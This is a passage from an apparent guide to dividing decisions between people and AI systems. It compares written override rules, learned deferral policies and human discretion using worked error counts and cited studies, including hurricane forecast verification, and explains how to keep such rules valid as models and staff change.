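A learned policy that defers only A1 makes 120 + 60 + 400 = 580 errors, just 20 fewer than the written rule. Its main benefit here is saving time, because the person reviews 1,200 cases instead of 2,000.

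### When the rejector makes mistakes

The figure of 580 depends on the rejector identifying every A1 case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that a wrong deferral decision increases the expected loss by the gap between the two sides' chances of error, adjusted for the cost of asking. Counting only errors, leaving an A1 case with the system adds 0.35 errors on average, while deferring an A2 case adds only 0.025 and deferring one of the other cases adds about 0.11.

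The policy's 20-error advantage therefore disappears if the rejector misses 58 of the 1,200 A1 cases, which is less than 5%. If it misses 10% of A1 and wrongly defers 10% of A2 and 2% of the others, these mistakes add 42 + 2 + 18 = 62 errors, for a total of 642 errors and 1,320 reviews. That is 42 more errors and 680 fewer reviews than under the written rule, so the policy is still the better choice if preventing an error is worth less than about 16 reviews.

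People can misapply a written rule too. If staff fail to recognise 10% of type A cases, the system decides 200 cases that the person should have taken, which adds 40 errors. This risk is small if software can check the case type, and larger if staff have to judge it.

### Discretion on the same cases

With discretion, the person reviews all 10,000 default outputs. If there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it. The final number of errors depends on how many of the system's 1,000 errors the person corrects and how many of its 9,000 right answers they wrongly override.

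| Arrangement | Errors | Cases the person looks at |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 1,000 | 0 |
| Person alone | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Written rule, applied perfectly | 600 | 2,000 |
| Written rule, 10% of type A missed | 640 | 1,800 |
| Learned policy, perfect rejector | 580 | 1,200 |
| Learned policy, with the mistakes above | 642 | 1,320 |
| Discretion, 50% of errors corrected and 1% of right answers spoiled | 590 | 10,000 |
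| Discretion, 50% of errors corrected and 5% of right answers spoiled | 950 | 10,000 |

A careful person with discretion can do better than the written rule. But the system gives nine right answers for every error, so someone who corrects half the errors still does more harm than good if they also overturn more than 5.6% of the right answers. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, so an office shouldn't assume the 1% figure without checking its own records.

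### What direct comparisons have found

Few studies directly compare these approaches, and most that do compare a learned policy with a confidence threshold. In the example, a threshold would be enough. If the system's confidence is calibrated, it is 55% on A1, 92.5% on A2 and 95% on the others, so deferring every case below 90% selects exactly the A1 cases.

According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, a confidence threshold is as good as the best possible rule if ranking cases by the system's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the expert who takes the deferred cases. A threshold can fail when the expert is good at only some kinds of case, when some cases are so noisy that the expert can't do better either, or when live cases differ from the training data.

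*Who Should Predict?* (2023) compares a threshold with six methods that take account of the person's accuracy. Across nine tasks with recorded human answers, including hate speech and chest X-rays, the threshold was the most accurate method on four and never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best. On three tests with simulated people, it was 5 to 11 points behind. This supports the earlier concern that simulated experts make learned deferral look better than it is. But some of the tests with real answers used only about 240 pictures, so the small differences in those tests may be due to chance.

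The paper recommends starting with two separate estimates, but in its results that method beat the threshold on only three of the nine tasks with real answers. So an office should probably try the threshold first.

Soen and colleagues used a second AI model as the expert and also found that the methods performed similarly on clean data. When the expert was a specialist, the threshold and one of the learned methods did extremely badly on a set of skin images. Another learned method, which directly predicts the difference between the model and the expert, failed on a set of tissue images. Training a rejector therefore doesn't guarantee avoiding the threshold's failures.

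*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for a learned policy over a threshold system, using pictures that people had labelled. However, the experiment added artificial noise to the human answers, and the threshold system chose among the available experts at random. Some of the learned policy's advantage must therefore come from choosing better experts rather than from better decisions about when to defer.

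Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared a threshold with people's own choices. Participants recruited online classified 100 pictures, and one group could hand any picture to an AI system:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI system alone | 77.0% |
| People choose which pictures to hand to the system | 74.0% |
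| System hands people the pictures on which its confidence is below 71.7% | 87.0% |

People chose badly because they misjudged their own ability. Among the harder pictures, they were no more likely to hand the system the hardest ones than the rest. In a second experiment, software handed over every picture for which the person reported less than the highest level of certainty. This raised accuracy by 2.7 points over free choice, but only to about the level the system reached alone.

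The comparison somewhat disadvantages discretion, because participants couldn't see the system's answer before choosing. It may also overstate how well the threshold works. As in the CoDoC tests, people answered every case and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers to use, so the 87% doesn't include any effect of seeing only hard pictures.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested five arrangements on people judging whether statements were true. The best one let the AI system decide when it was confident and gave people the other statements along with the system's assessment. Leaving out the assessment made no significant difference. When people saw the assessment and decided every case, they gave confident assessments too little weight and would have done better to follow them.

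This is good evidence for dividing the work, at least when the system is about as strong as GPT-4o, the model used in the experiment. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division would be negligibly more accurate than full automation.

### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Written rule | Learned policy | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | About 60 matched cases to detect a large gap on one case type | Often thousands of cases, many with human answers | None to start, but matched records to judge the results |
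| Fineness of distinction | As fine as staff can describe and recognise | Can separate groups that nobody has named | Limited to what the person notices |
| Rare and extreme cases | Good if the office knows the cause of the fault | Weak where there are few past examples | Good if the person recognises the situation |
| Facts only the person has | Covers those the office foresaw | Misses them unless they follow a pattern in the inputs | Can use any of them |
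| Explanation and audit | Staff can read the rule, and auditors can check compliance | Auditors can rerun it on old cases, but single decisions may be hard to explain | Depends on the reasons people record |
| Human workload | Depends on how common the case type is | Adjustable with a threshold | Someone looks at every case |
| Effect on people | They practise only on the listed types | They see mostly cases that are hard for the system | They see everything but may stop reading closely |

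### The case for written rules

A written rule gets most of the available benefit with little data and no new software. In the example, it removes 400 of the system's 1,000 errors, and a perfect learned policy removes only 20 more. An office that knows why the system fails can also write a rule before it has many failures to learn from. For example, if it knows a sensor is broken, it can have a person check that sensor's readings.

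The objection to written rules is that they are too coarse. In the example, the rule makes staff review 800 A2 cases without benefit. This is less of a problem if someone can describe how A1 and A2 differ, because the office can then narrow the rule. By the earlier formula, about 22 paired cases are enough to detect the person's 35-point advantage on A1. Detecting the system's 2.5-point advantage on A2 would take about 2,000, but the office only needs to know that any gain from reviewing A2 cases is too small to justify the time.

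Rules that restrict the size of a change are riskier than rules about case types. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, asked people to adjust sales forecasts for products with promotions. One group couldn't make small adjustments, another received advice on when to adjust, and a third could adjust as they liked. Neither the ban nor the advice improved accuracy. The ban prevented some unnecessary changes but also deterred useful ones and led people to make others too large. An office considering a minimum size for changes should try it with some of its staff first.

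### The case for learned policies

Learned policies are most useful when the important differences are numerous or hard to put into words. A radiology department's doctors might do better than its software on hundreds of small patterns, too many for anyone to remember a rule for each. With a learned policy, the department can also change how many cases it defers each day, whereas a written rule sends every case of the listed type for review.

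However, real people's strengths may not vary enough to make a learned policy much better than a simple threshold. The policy also needs human answers, although *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to reduce the number by choosing which cases to ask people about.

Another weakness is that people may change once the policy is in use. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out that learning to defer treats the human as a fixed decision maker who doesn't learn. A person who receives only A1 cases might get better at them, or might get tired and forget what an ordinary case looks like. If their accuracy on A1 falls from 90% to 88%, the policy makes 24 more errors and no longer does better than the written rule.

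An office can test the policy with people who receive only the deferred cases. Once the policy is running, the office can also send people a few randomly chosen cases that the system would normally decide, so that they stay familiar with ordinary cases. These extra cases add no errors to the output if the office records people's answers without using them.

### The case for discretion

Discretion is most useful when a person knows something the model doesn't, such as the professor's broken leg. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that it is hard for a model to identify when to defer to an expert whose information it can't see. In a new situation, such as the first week of an epidemic, past results may be a poor guide for both rules and models, and someone has to use their judgement.

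But discretion also covers ordinary cases, where people rarely have such facts. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues note in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) that people deciding whether to delegate a case usually don't know all the relevant factors, so they sort cases into categories. A person with discretion may therefore be following a personal rule that is as coarse as a written one and that nobody has checked against past results.

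Reviewing every case doesn't guarantee that people stay alert either. Stern, in *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process*, recalls Snellman's 1977 warning that forecasters who could simply modify automated guidance or pass it on would come to follow it blindly. Snellman expected forecasts to get worse as a result. They kept improving, but the guidance was improving too, so this doesn't prove that forecasters stayed alert.

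The best argument for discretion therefore supports letting people act on special facts, which an office can allow without inviting them to reconsider every output.

### Combining the methods

A workable scheme can use each method for the cases it handles best. The office first applies written rules for known faults, even when the system is confident, because its confidence may stay high when an input is wrong. It then uses a learned ranking, or a confidence threshold if that works as well, to choose the cases staff review in most of their remaining time. Staff may override the system in any other case if they can name a relevant fact it didn't have. The office logs that fact and later checks the result.

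Suppose the person in the example has time for 1,200 reviews. A written rule covers 100 A1 cases with a faulty input, and the ranking selects 1,000 of the other A1 cases. The person uses the last 100 reviews for exceptions outside A1, and the system is wrong in 80 of them. The errors are then:

| Part of the scheme | Errors |
|---|---|
| 1,100 A1 cases that the person decides | 110 |
| 100 A1 cases left to the system | 45 |
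| A2 and all other cases, before exceptions | 460 |
| Change from the exceptions, with 80 errors corrected and 20 created | −60 |
| Total | 555 |

This is 25 fewer errors than using all 1,200 reviews on A1. An A1 review prevents 0.35 errors on average, so if each case takes the same time, exceptions are a better use of that time only if the system is wrong in more than 67.5% of them. If it were wrong in 60%, exceptions would still reduce errors, but by less than the A1 reviews they replace.

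The office also needs a way for special facts to reach someone who can act on them. Staff won't notice an unusual note in a file if they never open the cases that the system decides. A phone call from a fire crew, by contrast, reaches the forecaster without anyone having to read every forecast. Where the facts are mostly in the files, the office has to have staff read some of the files or give the system access to the notes.

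Staff time can also run out because cases arrive in bursts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to overloaded experts when their accuracy must be learned from feedback that is delayed and covers only some cases. A simpler precaution is to reserve some staff time for cases covered by written rules and for exceptions, so that on busy days staff first cut back on cases taken from the ranking.

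### Turning learned patterns into rules

Another way to combine the methods is to let software find the pattern and then write it down. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) uses a series of small decision trees that people can read as a list of rules. Each tree either answers a case or passes it on, and the cases left at the end go to a more complex model. An office could send those cases to its staff instead.

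Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people rules for when to rely on an AI system. Their software looked for groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the system too much or too little. A language model described each group and refined the description using counterexamples, and people then learned the descriptions in a training session. The researchers chose this approach because people could understand it. They say a learned deferral policy would be an option if accuracy were the only goal.

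The training improved accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect on multiple-choice questions. Showing people the recommendations without the training made them do worse on the questions. An office should therefore test both whether a learned rule is correct and whether staff can use it.

People can also write their own rules for when to trust a model. Lai, Liao and colleagues (2022) tried this with a content moderation model in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, and report promising results from a randomised experiment. Written rules suit large numbers of low-stakes decisions, where checking each one would take too long.

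### Averaging instead of choosing

When outputs are numbers or probabilities, an office can average the person's answer with the system's. If both have errors that average zero, the same mean squared error $v$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the average has a mean squared error of

$$\frac{v(1+\rho)}{2}$$

With $v = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 3, better than either forecast alone. The gain disappears as the correlation approaches 1, because the two sides then make the same mistakes.

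Stern tested this at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology from August 2005 to August 2006, on forecasts for Melbourne one to seven days ahead. The averaged forecasts explained 41.3% of the variance in the weather, compared with 33.4% for the official human forecasts. They were also better for unusual weather, improving the threat score from 15.5% to 17.8% for fog and from 17.9% to 21.6% for thunder.

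With averaging, people don't have to decide when to trust the system, but they still have to answer every case themselves, so it saves no staff time. Averaging can also hide an important disagreement, as in the earlier example of blended wind forecasts.

### Questions for choosing

1. Does the office have matched records of default outputs, human answers and outcomes? If not, it should start collecting them, and limit written rules to faults with a known cause until it has enough.
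2. Do people do better than the system on any kind of case by enough to justify their time? If not, the system should decide, apart from exceptions for special facts.
3. Can someone describe those cases so that different staff would recognise the same ones? If so, a written rule is the natural first choice.
4. Would a confidence threshold find the remaining cases? The office should test one on past cases before it pays for a learned policy.
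5. Does a learned policy beat both the written rule and the threshold when it defers only as many cases as staff can handle? The comparison should count reviews as well as errors.
6. How often do staff learn something relevant that the system doesn't know, and how does it reach them? If this is rare, a logged exception is enough. If it happens in many cases, people need broader discretion and time to read the files.
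7. Which mistakes would be too harmful to leave to an average? Those cases need a written rule requiring human review, even if the system is usually right about them.
8. Do people remain accurate when they see only the cases the scheme gives them? A trial with real staff is the only reliable way to find out, and the office should run one before it relies on savings calculated from old records.

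## Keeping a rule valid as the system changes

An override rule is based on a comparison between people and an AI system, and either one's accuracy can change after an office writes the rule. In the worked example, people take over type A cases because they are right on 90% of them and the system on only 70%. Suppose an upgrade raises the system's accuracy on these cases to 92%. Of the 2,000 type A cases in every 10,000, people would still get 200 wrong, but the system would get only 160 wrong. The rule, which used to prevent 400 errors, would now add 40 and still require 2,000 reviews.

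Staff who follow the rule won't notice anything wrong, because they are as accurate as they ever were.

### Hurricane forecasts

Novak and colleagues estimated that one US weather model would need about 13 years to catch up with forecasters at predicting heavy rain. An AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than forecasters did in its first season of use.

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and wind speed of storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. After each season it scores its official forecasts and the models on identical cases. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the official track forecasts for 2025 beat nearly every model. The exception was the average of many runs of a Google DeepMind model. These are the average track errors in nautical miles:

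| Hours ahead | Atlantic, forecasters | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, forecasters | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the forecasters' from one to three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its lead as slight. By day five the forecasters were slightly more accurate. In the eastern Pacific, there was no real difference on the first day, and DeepMind's lead was largest on days four and five. A rule allowing forecasters to edit only the later days might have helped in the Atlantic but would have done harm in the eastern Pacific.

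But the samples are small. The five-day figures come from 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, many of them for the same few storms, so a couple of unusual storms could reverse the Atlantic result.

Forecasters did better with wind speed, about matching DeepMind's model in the Atlantic and beating it at every range in the eastern Pacific. Their most useful advantage was on storms that strengthen rapidly, which the center defines as gaining at least 30 knots in 24 hours. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts for these storms had smaller errors than the models at nearly every range and a better threat score.

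That type of case looks well suited to a rule, but the center only began using AI models in its operations in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A three-season comparison therefore mostly covers older models, and the center would have to repeat it with DeepMind's before relying on it.

The 2026 season has moved the balance further. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September DeepMind's track errors for five-day forecasts were as much as 30% below the official ones. On wind speed, its model only kept pace with the forecasters. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their recent biases. These figures cover only part of a season, but they agree with those for 2025.

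In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model. This was a fair comparison with the older models, but the National Hurricane Center's own figures contradict it for track forecasts in 2025.

### Steadiness

People planning an evacuation care about how stable a forecast is, as well as its track error. Models can move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, while forecasters prefer to shift it gradually. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions jumped around far more.

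An office that scored only accuracy would tell its forecasters to stop adjusting the storm track, and would unintentionally lose steadiness from one forecast to the next. It should score steadiness separately and check whether a forecaster is needed to provide it, since software can average successive runs. Suppose four runs put a storm's landfall at 0, 60, 10 and 50 km along a coast. Averaging each consecutive pair gives 30, 35 and 30 km, so the forecast moves by 5 km at a time instead of 40 to 60. But if the storm really had shifted by 60 km, the averaged forecast would at first have moved only 30 km.

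A forecaster may do better than that average because they have other evidence about whether a shift is real. In the eNCA article, Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, told the news agency AFP that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The center could measure whether this makes their forecasts both steadier and more accurate than averaged ones.

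### Warnings that outlive the fault

Some rules go out of date because the fault they were meant to correct is fixed. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted hurricane tracks well but predicted storms that were much too weak. Its wind speed forecasts were less accurate than a simple forecast based on past averages, so forecasters had good reason for a standing warning against relying on them.

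In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that, according to Lowry, cut the model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on storms from 2025. The warning may now be obsolete, but only for the version of the model that produces a single forecast. The correction doesn't yet cover the ensembles, which professional forecasters use more, so a note that just says the European AI model is too weak would no longer be right for both versions. The office should wait for results from live storms before it deletes the warning, because a correction can do better on past storms than on new ones.

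The Australian Bureau of Meteorology went through a change like this in August 2024, when it moved its rainfall forecasts to IMPROVER, with a machine-learning method for calibrating them. Owen, Abellan and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a sustainable workflow for post-processing development and evaluation* that three-hourly rain forecasts became more accurate and that daily forecasts distinguished better between rain and no rain. Forecasters no longer had to make routine edits to correct the old guidance, which saved them a lot of time.

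A forecaster who kept making those edits would have corrected the same fault twice, as in the earlier example of mountain winds.

Users told the Bureau that the new system had shortcomings of its own with rare, very heavy rain. This could justify replacing the old rule with a new one if forecasters turn out to predict such rain better than the system does.

Rules about rare events are especially hard to keep up to date, because an office needs many years of data to judge them. The Weather Prediction Center's *WPC Formal Publications* includes an evaluation of its extreme rain forecasts from 2012 to 2024, by Stovern, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), and an earlier one for 2001 to 2011. Periods this long contain enough extreme storms to study, but they also span several generations of weather models. If forecasters' advantage had fallen steadily from 12 points in 2012 to nothing in 2024, the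 average for the period would still be 6 points. An office should therefore check the trend before it bases a rule on the average.

### When a new version is worse

New versions can also be worse on some kinds of cases, and an average may hide the decline. Suppose an upgrade to a language model raises its accuracy from 95% to 97% on 9,000 coding tasks but lowers it from 95% to 85% on another 1,000. The model makes 80 fewer errors overall, so the upgrade looks like an improvement.

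Before the upgrade, a company that had found no weakness on those 1,000 tasks might have written a rule letting the model do them without review. That rule would have been reasonable until the upgrade made it wrong. To catch this, the company would have to retest the types of cases on which the old version had no known fault. It should also grade the model's work directly, since the model's own account may leave out a problem.

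### People change too

People's accuracy can vary a lot within a day, even on easy tasks. Mou and colleagues give the example of radiologists who cleared fewer healthy women as the morning went on. Among crowdworkers who labelled small pictures online, they also found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

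Variation in a person's accuracy matters more as the system improves. Suppose a person is right on 95% of type A cases early in the day and 85% late in the day. If the system is right on 70%, the person should take these cases all day. If the system improves to 88%, the person should take them only early in the day, even though their average of 90% is still higher than the system's.

People can also lose skill by relying on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some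 of the drop. But if AI use also contributed, the figures a deferral policy uses for how well people work alone go out of date once those people have worked with AI for a while.

New staff also change the comparison between people and the AI system. Bary and colleagues note that trained deferral systems need significant retraining when the experts change. A written rule is easier to maintain, but it is still based on the results of the people the office measured.

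### Why deferral hides the evidence

An office that uses the AI system for some cases and people for the rest normally records only one answer per case:

| | Cases the system decides | Cases people decide |
|---|---|---|
| System's answer | Recorded | Missing, unless the office runs the system anyway |
| Person's answer | Missing, unless a person also answers a sample | Recorded |

The office needs the two missing answers to find out whether it should move the line between the groups. In the opening example, the improvement to 92% appears only in the top right-hand cell.

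The office can fill that cell with little extra work by running the system on type A cases as well and storing the output without using it. People shouldn't see this output unless they normally would. If the office trained the classifier and rejector together, the stored answers show how well this classifier would do on type A cases, but not how well a retrained one could do.

Filling the bottom left-hand cell takes staff time. The office can use the random sample described earlier, in which people answer some of the cases that the system decides. If they answer 1% of the 8,000 cases outside type A, they do 80 extra reviews, which adds 4% to the 2,000 they already do.

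Without such a sample, a policy can stay outdated. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when its expert's performance recovers. Suppose a moderator judges a new kind of post badly for a week, and the system stops sending them such posts. The moderator may be as good as ever by the following Monday, but the system's most recent evidence is from the bad week.

When outcomes depend on the decision, as in lending or bail, the office needs the true outcome as well as both answers, and getting it involves the difficulties described earlier.

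### Tying a rule to a version

Every rule should state which version of the system it applies to. The version includes anything that can change the output, such as the model, its instructions, its settings and the data it receives. A product's name is not precise enough. In 2026, according to eNCA, the National Hurricane Center added DeepMind's model to some of the forecasting aids that average several models. Any rule of thumb a forecaster had for one of these aids in 2025 was therefore based on a different mix of models.

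An office that buys its system may not hear about changes. It should ask the supplier to announce them in advance and to keep the old version available for a while. It can also check for changes by running the same few hundred stored cases through the system every week. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same input, a sudden difference means something has changed.

A rule also needs an expiry date, because people and cases change even when the software doesn't. The National Hurricane Center does something similar with its forecast cone, which shows where a storm may go. Every year, it resizes the cone so that two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years would fall inside. The radius for two-day Atlantic forecasts is 62 nautical miles in 2026, 5 fewer than in 2025. This schedule corrects the cone even if nobody notices that it is too wide. But because the calculation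 uses five years of errors, the cone adjusts slowly when forecasts improve quickly.

When a rule expires or the system's version changes, the office can keep the rule in force until the retest is finished or suspend it until then. It should decide which to do in advance, based on how much it would lose if each choice turned out to be wrong. For the type A rule, suppose the time a review takes counts as much as 5 percentage points of accuracy. If the upgrade made no difference to type A, suspending the rule loses 20 points of accuracy and saves time worth 5 points, a net loss of 15. If the upgrade raised the system's accuracy to 92%, keeping the rule loses 2 points of accuracy and time worth 5 points, a total loss of 7. The office should therefore keep the rule during the retest unless it thinks the chance of such an improvement is above 15/22, or about 68%.

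The earlier fixed correction of 3 knots to the wind forecasts is different, because wrongly keeping it is as bad as wrongly dropping it. It reduces the mean squared error by 9 while the forecasts are 3 knots too low, and increases it by 9 if the new version has no bias. The office should therefore suspend the correction as soon as it thinks the bias is more likely than not to have been repaired, for instance because the supplier's notes mention a repair.

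### Testing the new version on past cases

The quickest test is to run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes and compare its answers with the old version's and with people's recorded answers. The old results still hold where the two versions agree, so the office can concentrate on the cases where they differ.

Suppose the office has 2,000 stored type A cases, and the new version changes 480 of the answers. It corrects 460 errors and makes 20 right answers wrong, a net gain of 440, which raises accuracy from 70% to 92%. If the outcomes aren't on record, experts have to supply them for only the 480 changed cases to measure the improvement. The 20 new errors are worth examining because, if they have something in common, they may be a new case type for people to take.

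The Australian Bureau is testing remedies for its heavy-rain problem in this way. Owen and colleagues describe running three modified versions on past weather and comparing them with the version in use, using both individual storms and overall scores. One score treats an area of rain as an object and divides the error into errors of location, amount and pattern. This division is useful for writing rules as well as repairing software. A forecaster might be able to improve a forecast that puts the right amount of rain 50 km too far east, but would need different evidence to improve one that has too little rain everywhere.

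They also found it hard to run the system in testing exactly as it runs in daily use, because each forecast requires processing tens of thousands of files. An office should first confirm that its test setup reproduces some of the old version's published outputs. Otherwise it may write a rule for a system its staff never use.

The stored cases must also be ones the new version didn't train on. Even then, people's stored answers may not show how they will work with the new version. If they saw the old version's output when they answered, their answers will include some of its mistakes.

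### Shadow running

Before replacing the old version, the office should run the new one on live cases for a time and record its output without acting on it. Live cases are certain to be new to the system, and the test covers the data and equipment the office actually has.

It can also reveal problems that no archive contains. Cangialosi and colleagues note that forecasts from some of the AI models available in 2025 didn't consistently arrive in time for forecasters to use. A model that does well on past storms is no help if its forecast arrives after the deadline. If a rule requires staff to leave the model's output alone, it also needs to cover what they should do when there is no output.

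The National Hurricane Center used a version of this approach. Hogsett says the center and its partners tested the new AI models thoroughly before using them in any operational decisions, then brought them in as one source among others while forecasters gained experience. In that second stage, forecasters could see the new models' output, which may have improved their own forecasts, so it wasn't pure shadow running. An office that wants a clean comparison should hide the new output from the people whose work it is measuring.

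Shadow running should last until every type of case covered by a rule has come up often enough to test that rule, which may take longer than the supplier would like. For example, a month in spring can't test a rule about winter wind. If the upgrade can't wait, the office can install it for common cases and keep the old rules for rare ones until it has more results.

### Watching for change between versions

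Most changes are unannounced, but the office now records the system's answers on type A cases, so it can calculate the gap between people and the system every month. With 200 such cases a month and independent errors, the monthly estimate of a true 20-point gap will have a standard error of about 3.9 points.

If the office investigated whenever the gap fell two standard errors below 20, it would have a false alarm in roughly one year out of four. It should instead use three standard errors, which means investigating when the gap falls below about 8 points, so that false alarms are rare. This rule would catch the upgrade to 92% in its first month, because the gap would be around −2. It would usually miss a drop from 20 points to 15, so the office should also look at the average over several months.

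The office can see within days whether people and the system disagree less often than before, even if the true answers take a year to arrive. If errors are independent and there are two possible answers, they disagree on 34% of type A cases before the upgrade and about 16% after it. This drop doesn't show who has changed or who is right, since disagreement would also fall if people started copying the system, but it is a good reason to bring the retest forward.

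People's advantage over the system can also shrink because the mix of cases changes, even if neither the people nor the system has changed. In the later version of the example, 60% of type A cases were in group A1, where people were 35 points better than the system, and 40% were in A2, where they were 2.5 points worse. If A1's share fell to 20%, perhaps because one clinic closed, people's advantage on type A would fall from 20 points to 5. The remedy is to narrow the rule to A1, if someone can describe that group. Retraining the staff or blaming the software would be a mistake.

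When the office has only one side's results, it needs another way to tell a decline from a run of hard cases. The National Hurricane Center compares its errors with those of a simple statistical forecast that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. Skill is the percentage by which the official forecast improves on this baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_{\text{baseline}} - e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}$$

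In 2025, the average error in official two-day forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms rose to 13.7 knots, from 10.0 over the previous five years. The baseline forecast's error also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, because the storms were harder to predict. The forecasters hadn't become worse, since their skill, the percentage by which their error was lower than the baseline's, was 40.7%, slightly higher than the earlier 39.4%.

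A hospital could do the same with an old, unchanging version of its software. If the old version's accuracy on this month's images falls as much as the doctors' does, the images are probably harder.

### Retiring or rewriting the rule

After the retest, the office has to decide whether people's advantage still justifies their time, which doesn't require proving that the system is now better. In the example, detecting the system's 2-point lead on type A would take about 3,200 paired cases by the earlier formula. But if the time spent on reviews is valued at 5 points, the rule is worth keeping only if people lead by more than 5. Because they actually trail by 2, they are 7 points below that threshold, and about 260 cases are enough to show that they fall short of it.

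If people still outperform the system by enough to justify their time, the office renews the rule with the new version's name and a new date. If they do better on only some cases of that type, it narrows the rule to those cases. If they no longer do better on any, it retires the rule, except where a wrong answer would be so harmful that the office wants a person to look regardless of average performance.

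Retiring a rule means removing it everywhere it appears, including checklists, training slides and any tool with the old correction built in. Staff also need to know why the rule was retired. Someone who has been told for three years that the system is bad at type A cases will keep distrusting it on those cases and, if given discretion, will override it.

The office should keep the old rule on file with its version number. Suppliers sometimes withdraw a faulty upgrade and go back to the previous version, and the office may then need the old rule again the same day. The rule may not work as well as before, though, because people who haven't handled type A cases for a year could have lost some of their skill. The small random sample also keeps a few people in practice and shows how good they still are.

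### Deferral systems under changed data

The learned policies described earlier are mostly fixed once trained and tend to do worse when the data change, as Montreuil (2026) acknowledges in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*. One comparison, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025), suggests that simpler methods may cope better. The researchers trained systems to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Two systems learned when to defer, and five others deferred when a measure of the model's uncertainty was above a threshold. The researchers added blur or noise to the test photographs and measured each system's accuracy on the images it did not defer.

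A system that defers well should become more accurate on the images it keeps as it hands over more. With noisy photographs, one of the learned systems became less accurate instead, because it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. In training, it had apparently learned the shortcut of deferring images of diseased eyes whether or not it could classify them. Settings meant to make the other learned system defer more sometimes made it defer less.

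Most of the uncertainty-based systems held up better, but on noisy images only two kept improving as they deferred more, and one of those gave such tiny uncertainty values that it would be hard to set a threshold for it. The study used one set of photographs, two learned methods and artificial damage, so it doesn't show that thresholds are always more robust. It also measured performance only on the images that the systems kept, and a hospital would need to know how well doctors did on the ones they deferred.

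The researchers tried the systems on photographs from a camera that wasn't represented in the training data. None of the systems classified them acceptably, so there was no point in analysing which images to defer. This may be the most useful result for hospitals. One that buys a new camera should treat the system as a new version and send every image to a doctor until it has tested the system with that camera.

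### Switching between policies

If ordinary deferral works on familiar cases but fails on unfamiliar ones, a system could use a different policy for each. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* and report that two such methods detected fraud better than existing ones. An earlier version with the same title (Pearson, 2024) explains the methods and gives detailed figures.

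The first method measures how closely a new case resembles the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the resemblance falls, the system moves its own probabilities towards equal and its estimate of each expert towards that expert's average record. Suppose the system estimates that an expert has a 95% chance of being right on a case, and the expert's average is 80%. The method averages the two figures on the log-odds scale, using the resemblance as the weight on the first. With a resemblance of 0.5 the estimate becomes about 90%, and with 0.1 it becomes about 82%.

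The second method uses conformal prediction to list the labels whose past examples resemble the new case. If the list is empty, the case appears unlike the past examples, so the method sends it to a person. All other cases go through ordinary deferral.

Pearson tested both on applications for bank accounts, after randomly altering a fifth of the test cases. The table gives the average cost per 100 cases, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056:

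| Alteration | Ordinary deferral | Defer unfamiliar cases only | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.07 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 5.06 |
| Categories only | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.80 | 4.81 |
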